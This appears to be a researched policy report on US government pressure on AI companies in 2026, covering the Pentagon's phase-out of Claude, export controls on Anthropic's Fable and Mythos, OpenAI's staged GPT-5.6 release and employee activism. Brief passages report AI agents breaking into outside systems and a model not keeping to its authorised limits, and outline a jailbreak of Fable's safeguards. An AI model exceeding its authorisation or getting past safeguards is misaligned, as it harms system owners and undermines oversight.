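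The order also took a long time to travel down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. Its research laboratory notified contractors seven weeks later, on 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. Breaking Defense found no explanation for the Air Force's delay, which might have been deliberate or just a wait for someone's approval. The laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September, four weeks early, to leave time for paperwork. Since it set an earlier deadline than it had to, it probably wasn't trying to protect Claude. Some contractors had apparently heard about the September date before July.

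Contractors had to find out where they were using Claude before they could remove it, which was hard because software companies often build on each other's products. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Claude, that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In March, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may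 have improved since then, but Michael also had an interest in describing the change as a success.

In October a spokesperson said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Michael's answer on CNBC on 20 November left open the possibility that some use continued. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for war or supply-chain activities, or "for those things that they refuse to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

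One of these could be cybersecurity. The California ruling cites April news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". If the NSA was still using Mythos in October, the spokesperson's statement was too broad, but outsiders can't inspect classified systems to find out.

### Was it resistance?

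Some staff deliberately delayed complying, if the people who spoke to Reuters were accurate, but nobody knows how common this was. Reuters quoted only a few people, and press reports tend to leave out staff who comply quietly. The contractor who said career IT staff "hate this move" was describing other people's feelings.

They mostly complained about losing a good tool. None of the staff quoted in the story defended Anthropic's two limits or said that a replacement would be dangerous. The case therefore shows how an unpopular order is carried out in a large organisation, but it is little evidence of whether an AI tester would defend a safety finding, because a tester who gives in may have to sign something he believes is false, while these officials mostly faced slower work.

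The six-month allowance also makes it hard to tell who disobeyed. An official who uses all 180 days has still complied, and the chief information officer who bet on a settlement may never have intended to miss the deadline.

It was reasonable to expect that the order might be reversed. In April, White House officials had what Anthropic called productive talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" on 2 September, and that Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk. An official who hears both statements may delay because he expects his superiors to change their minds, without wanting to defy them.

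There are at least four other explanations for the delays, and each would leave different traces in the Pentagon's records.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Recertification | A contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months | Staff lost simple chat accounts early, while classified systems changed late |
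| Software built on Claude | Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven | Units with more software built on Claude took longer |
| Wartime use | The military was using Claude in the Iran war | Units supporting the war moved last and applied for exemptions |
| Uncertainty in court | A judge blocked the designation in March | Work slowed after rulings for Anthropic and sped up after rulings against it |
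| Foot-dragging | Staff described it to Reuters | Even easy removals came late, and staff kept building new things on Claude |

The recertification estimate looks too long for most of the work. If Michael's figure is right, the Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work in just over six months, half the lower estimate. It may have shortened the usual checks, or the estimate may have been too pessimistic. Either way, widespread obstruction seems unlikely at that pace, especially since Maven, which looked like one of the hardest systems to change, had switched months before the deadline.

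People may have prepared to return to Claude because they did not know how the courts would rule, and the outcome is still uncertain. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A contractor who kept a way back to Claude might simply have wanted to avoid the expense of rebuilding everything twice.

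The best evidence of foot-dragging is the technologist's remark about workflows. Recertification can explain why an old system kept running on Claude, but not why someone would create new automated tasks on a model they had been told to remove. But an analyst with urgent work and no replacement for Claude might have created them without meaning to resist.

The Pentagon could settle much of this from its own files. Access logs would show when each unit stopped using Claude and whether it had built anything new on Claude after 6 March. Davies's office should also have the exemption requests, which would help distinguish units that asked to keep Claude and explained why, as the order allowed, from units that disobeyed by keeping it past 29 September without asking.

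## How do AI companies respond when a government presses them over a release?

An AI company is freer to refuse than a Pentagon employee, because the government needs legal authority to stop the company from selling a model. In 2026, however, the leading American companies obeyed formal orders and mostly complied with informal requests, while saying publicly that they disliked both. Anthropic refused one request in June, and the government forced it to comply the same day.

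| Model | Who pressed | Legal basis | What the company did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | White House, Treasury and Commerce officials | At first none, then an export-control order | Refused the request, obeyed the order | 12 to 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Two White House offices | None; it was a request | Agreed to a limited release | 26 June to 9 July |
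| New models for UK AISI (both companies) | Office of the National Cyber Director | None known | Anthropic apparently complied; OpenAI's answer is unknown | Reported on 24 September, reversal reported on 11 October |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, which used it to find and fix software flaws. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and met no objection.

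Some officials were still uneasy. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

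Amazon's researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about this, and later told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought it up on a call about something else. But another person told Politico that Amazon was answering a request for feedback from the administration (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Jassy also told Bessent that other companies' frontier models worried him.

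The next morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not remove all of Fable's safeguards. Officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

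White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's version on X, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order reluctantly after he refused.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios, when Amodei realised that evening that the models would have to go offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

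### The legal basis

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for an export. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers cited in the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS require licences when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

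Neither was a good fit. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national. BIS had also advised in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use Fable receive only its replies, never its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The government could answer that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of those replies, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic itself has often warned about.

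When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, the company obeyed and objected on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all frontier releases. It did not dispute that officials should have the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to use that power through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

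### What Anthropic gave up to get its models back

By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington. They worked on a new classifier, a small automated system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes as not good enough, and that agency heads gradually approved the later ones.

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

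Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The gain in safety may have been small, because Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model the company tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

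Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to Amazon's report, though she got the report from Anthropic. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but the published accounts don't include the results, so outsiders can't compare them with the company's.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Lutnick's letter, which Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes from Reuters. The company separately offered officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according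 to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The controls lasted 18 days, but none of these promises has a published end date.

### Where were the career export-control staff?

They hardly appear in any account. Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, joined some of the calls on 12 June. In July he told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

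Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that such assessments were CAISI's job. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, so any evaluation must have been quick, unless agencies had done much of it before Fable came out.

When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited BIS's own evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It is not publicly known whether career staff wrote that evaluation or were consulted about the original order. In April, a Democratic member of the same committee had blamed much of BIS's dysfunction on the administration leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff", as quoted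 in *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). She was talking about AI chip exports, so her complaint is only a reason to ask whether career staff were involved in these decisions.

### Security or retaliation?

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so some people suspected the order was a punishment. Sacks denied any connection. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, yet the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official replied that no other available model was as capable as Mythos.

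The officials' next actions partly support that answer. Within two weeks they also restricted a model from OpenAI, a company on much better terms with the White House, because they thought it was as capable as Mythos. They let Anthropic's models return once they were satisfied with the fix. But OpenAI learned of the limits before its launch, while Anthropic got 90 minutes to take down models that customers were already using. The officials were probably worried about security and acted more harshly because they distrusted Anthropic, although nobody outside the government can rule out a worse motive.

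### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June. On 25 June, a day before the launch, it became public that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross heads, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The two offices wanted OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before, and a source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

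No law required OpenAI to accept the limits. A source told CNN that the company did so as a path towards a public launch. Altman told staff in a memo that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a "couple of weeks later".

OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public. Altman's memo described the government approving access "customer by customer", while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The public wording would also fit an arrangement in which OpenAI only informed officials and still decided who got access. The announcement did openly object to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

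CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

A White House official disputed the idea of a green light, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's memo or with what Lutnick reportedly wanted. Later in July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

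The effect of the request is less certain. OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release, including that benchmarks can't capture every way people might misuse a model. It might have started with a small group even without the request, though it probably would have chosen the group itself.

### The request about British testers

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump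 tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which gives the report more support than American insiders alone would.

Anthropic seems to have complied. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the company launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Anthropic may therefore have been following a general restriction rather than a request aimed at British testers. The company declined to comment on the Politico story, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

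OpenAI also declined to comment. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model before its release in early September. That could mean that OpenAI ignored the request, that American agencies had already tested Astra, or that the request came later. The published accounts do not say when the request was made.

The British government avoided a quarrel with Washington, saying that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week, arguing for the institute to play a leading role in AI safety, so a public complaint that Washington was undermining it would have been badly timed.

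On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The reason is unclear, so the change can't be credited to British diplomacy or company lobbying.

### Does the president's opposition to slowing AI change releases?

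In all three cases, officials wanted to withhold a model from someone. The president, however, argued in speeches against restraining AI. In September he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and on the 26th he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models that month, according to the Associated Press.

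On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and those measures do not determine when a company may release a model. On the same day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

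OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company could withhold a major model while the president was speaking against slowing down. It is weak evidence of whether he could have changed that decision, because there is no report that anyone in the government asked OpenAI to release the model. The company also had strong reasons for caution. Reuters reported that Australian officials disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. A few weeks after that disclosure, releasing a model known to exceed its limits would have been a serious legal and commercial risk.

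No clear public evidence shows that a presidential statement changed any release or pause between October and December 2026. Companies may have learned more from what officials did than from what Trump said. His administration promised no brakes but had held back models from two companies in June, so an executive who took the speeches literally would have misjudged the administration.

### Why companies concede different things

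Anthropic refused an informal request and OpenAI accepted one, but their circumstances were different. Anthropic had already released Fable and said it was recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, while OpenAI only had to delay a launch. Anthropic also thought officials had misread a specific technical finding. OpenAI faced a general worry about a powerful model, which is harder to rebut.

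The order against Anthropic also made it riskier for AI companies to refuse government requests. Suppose OpenAI expected that a similar order would keep GPT-5.6 off the market for 18 days, and that a day of limited release would do half as much harm to its business as a day off the market. Accepting 13 days of limits would then do as much harm as 6.5 days off the market. If p is the chance that refusing leads to an order, refusing would lead to an average of 18p days off the market, so OpenAI does better by accepting when p is above 6.5/18, or about 36%. The one-half is invented, but the example shows why a single order can make companies more likely to accept later requests. Before 12 June, a company could reasonably have put p close to zero because the government had never issued such an order.

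Government contracts may also have mattered. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and made a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work, so OpenAI had more military business to lose. But none of the sources on GPT-5.6 gives this as a reason.

A restriction hurts a company more when its competitors don't face it. While Fable was offline, customers could switch to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and some might not have come back. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason as well as a principled one to ask for rules that apply to every frontier developer, although Chinese developers would still be outside those rules.

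Both companies had also confidentially filed to go public. Investors dislike the risk that a letter could take a company's best product off the market overnight, which gives executives a reason to settle quickly. This may help explain why Anthropic promised so much in June, but it can't explain why the two companies answered differently, since both had filed.

### When companies press the government

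The Fable order began with a warning from Amazon. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. Some of them may have competed with Anthropic, but Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. It is unclear whether Jassy expected his warning to lead to export controls.

Others lobbied to end the restrictions. More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter that cited international competition and the need to fix vulnerable networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). Members of Congress also wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June with questions about the order.

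Anthropic is now trying to influence how officials judge the next case. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

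An agreed scale would make it harder for officials to act on a vague fear or to treat one company more harshly than another. But it would also let the companies help write the standard the government judges them by. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to get regulation that suited it. Officials could guard against a scale that favors the companies by having CAISI or UK AISI test it on jailbreaks the companies did not choose.

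## What do AI company employees do about political pressure, and does it work?

AI company employees have responded to government demands with open letters, a court brief, a union drive and resignations. They did not stop OpenAI or Google from signing Pentagon contracts in 2026. But a public backlash that included OpenAI's own staff led OpenAI to tighten the surveillance terms in its contract, and two researchers who resigned from Google DeepMind probably got Google to relax a lifetime ban on criticising the company.

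### Project Maven and after

In 2018 nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images. Several employees also resigned, and Google eventually abandoned the contract (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

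This is the best-known success of employee protest in AI, but it is a poor guide to 2026. Nobody in the government was threatening Google, so the company was free to give up the work. The Pentagon also got its software, because Amazon and Microsoft took over, according to ETV Bharat's *Google And OpenAI Employees Back Anthropic In Pentagon Blacklist Legal Battle* (2026). Google dropped its promise in February 2025. By April 2026 it had won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract and supplied its Gemini model to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

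The table lists the main actions and what happened after each one, whether or not the action caused it.

| When | Action | Aim | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nearly 4,000 Google employees sign a petition | Leave Project Maven | Google left, and competitors took over |
| February and March 2026 | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees sign a joint letter | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal, then tightened its surveillance terms |
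| March 2026 | More than 30 employees of the two companies file a court brief | Support Anthropic's lawsuit | A judge blocked the designation, but an appeals court later upheld it |
| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski resigns from OpenAI | Protest against the Pentagon deal | No known change |
| April 2026 | More than 600 Google employees sign a letter | Refuse classified military work | Google signed a deal the same day |
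| May to December 2026 | Google DeepMind staff in London seek a union | End military use, gain a right to refuse work | Google declined voluntary recognition |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Slow AI development collectively | Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Warn the public about AI | The same call followed within days |
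| October 2026 | Two Google DeepMind researchers speak out after resigning | Protest against military work | Google said it would not enforce its ban on criticism by former staff |

### The joint letter and OpenAI's contract

By 27 February, the day the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff separately asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. The joint letter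 had nearly 900 signatures by 11 March and eventually almost a thousand.

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon that same Friday and quoted the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" or to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

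The surveillance clause used the phrase "private information", which might not cover the locations, browsing histories and financial details that data brokers legally sell to anyone. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language saying that the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance using "commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. According to Axios, the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet formally signed it.

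The additions did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, which were half of what the letter was about. OpenAI argued that its models could not power such weapons because they would run only in the cloud and the company would control their safeguards. On surveillance, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument over whether the new wording protects Americans whose data the military collects while watching someone else. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised further doubts about how far it would go along with the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, was more satisfied. TechRadar quoted him as saying that the new wording addressed legitimate questions about legal surveillance, but that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

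It is easier to show that the backlash changed the contract than to say how much employees contributed. Within three days of agreeing to the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon himself to rework it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his admission that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He posted this to employees before sharing it publicly, so he evidently cared what they thought, and some of them had publicly criticised the deal.

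But some ChatGPT users were also cancelling their accounts and switching to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman was answering thousands of questions on X. The Pentagon could easily agree to the change, since it had just fallen out with Anthropic and was already saying it had no intention of spying on Americans.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation needed more deliberation. No published account connects any term of the contract to her departure.

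### Helping a competitor in court

Within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief, a submission from people who have relevant expertise but are not parties to the case. The employees argued that blacklisting Anthropic "introduces unpredictability in our industry" and could discourage professionals from debating the risks of AI, according to Telegraph India.

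The signatories' employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion, which makes the brief more credible than one from Anthropic's own staff. Signing it was also less risky for them than attacking their own company would have been. OpenAI itself had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

A judge temporarily blocked the designation later that month. There is little reason to credit the employees with the ruling, because Anthropic's lawyers made the main legal arguments and Microsoft had also filed a brief supporting the company. Workers at other technology companies had appealed directly to the Pentagon in an open letter, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not withdraw the designation.

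### Google signs anyway

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a proposed deal for classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. They argued mainly that Google would be unable to see how the military used its models on classified networks cut off from the internet, and so would have to take the Pentagon's word for it.

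Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. The deal also bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "without human oversight". These limits resemble what the joint letter requested in February, so that protest may have had some influence. But they could equally be the result of OpenAI asking the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company.

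The Google employees' letter arrived on the day of signing, so it is a weak test of what they could have achieved earlier. Still, Google's leaders had known about their staff's objections for two months. OpenAI faced fewer signatories but was losing customers, and it changed its contract, which suggests that signatures alone put limited pressure on a company.

### Two resignations and a lifetime ban

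Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, tried to change the company from inside before she left. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she wrote to colleagues in August 2025 about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel. A senior manager refused to let her discuss it at a team meeting. When she posted news articles in internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide".

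Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She officially resigned on 20 October. In Hirschman's terms, she used voice until she thought it was hopeless and then chose exit. She kept speaking out afterwards, even though her contract banned her from criticising Google for life.

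Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, posted the text of the ban on X on 21 October. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. On 3 November, Google said it had removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts stayed the same, but by December the company was considering changing them too, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

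The evidence that employees caused a change is better here than in the other cases. Kirsch had formally raised the same clause in September and says nothing happened. Google gave way nine days after he and Liguori made it public. The main difference was publicity, which also led current staff to check their contracts and complain. But Google gave up little, partly because British whistleblower law already overrides such clauses in some cases, and the concession did not affect the military contracts.

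### Asking for a slowdown

Employees have also pressed for more caution than the president wanted. In July more than 1,100 people from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for a collective slowdown in AI development. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* gives the total as over 1,200. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone.

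On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported him. Both had heard similar worries from their employees. But Amodei might have made the same appeal without the letter or Coxon's resignation. He had warned about AI for years, and between the letter and his appeal, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

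### The union at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London began organising in February 2025, after Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. In May 2026 they asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They want Google to end the use of its AI by the American and Israeli militaries, restore the promise, set up an independent ethics body and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU has raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

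On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The staff organisers came to think management wasn't taking the talks seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. Google says it has listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

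Winning the ballot would not let staff cancel a contract. UK law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions (Semafor, *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize*, 2026), and Google argues that staff may bargain over things like hours and holiday but not over which technologies they build. The union may have a better chance of winning a personal right to refuse certain work, which is arguably closer to a working condition. The union could also embarrass the company in public, which is how Liguori and Kirsch got their result.

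### How many employees agree?

Signatories are usually a small share of the workforce. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and nearly 5% signed the Maven petition. It had about 190,000 at the end of 2025, and only about 0.3% signed the letter of April 2026. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reported 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on the joint letter as of 28 February. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees then, roughly 2% of its staff had signed, compared with 0.3% at Google.

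These shares are hard to interpret because the workforce includes many people who don't build AI. In 2025, more than 1,000 of Amazon's 1.53 million employees, less than 0.1%, signed a letter about AI. They ranged from IT technicians to cashiers at Whole Foods (Fortune, 2025). At Google, the share could be far higher than 0.3% among DeepMind's researchers, who would be the hardest employees to replace.

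A letter also records only the views of those who sign it. An employee might not sign because she disagrees, hasn't heard of it or is afraid. In 2024, Google fired American employees who had protested against Nimbus. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* says the firings first drew Liguori's attention to the contract. Employees who support military work have little reason to organise when their company is already doing it. Google mentions staff who oppose the union, but they may object to unions in general rather than to this union's views on the military.

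No survey of a random sample of staff at these companies appears to have been published. The union's vote can't replace one, because only CWU members voted. The union reported that 98% of voters backed the bid for recognition. If 200 of the roughly 1,000 eligible employees had been members and all had voted, that would mean 196 supporters, about a fifth of those eligible. A ballot of all eligible employees would be much more informative, but it would measure support for a union rather than opinions of the Pentagon.

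### Where bargaining power comes from

Companies listen to AI researchers mainly because researchers are hard to replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites research by Haydn Belfield that attributes the success of past activism to high demand for scarce talent and a shared culture among AI workers. Google DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that management worries a lot about losing staff and that the company hasn't had layoffs in years. New hires also take time to learn systems that may be out of date before their training ends.

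One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the way to stop a controversial project is to make it cost more than it is worth. By that reasoning, a few dozen resignations would worry executives more than a few hundred signatures do. Pentagon deals with the leading AI companies were reportedly worth up to $200 million each. If losing a senior researcher cost Google $5 million in delays and recruitment, it would take 40 departures, or about 7% of those who signed the April letter, to match a $200 million contract. The $5 million is an invented figure, and the real threshold may be higher, because a company that turns down the Pentagon also risks its other government business.

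Researchers can usually move to a competitor, but that helps less when competitors have agreed to similar military contracts, as OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all have. An employee who leaves one of these companies over the contracts and still wants to work at a leading American AI company has few options besides Anthropic, which can hire only some of them.

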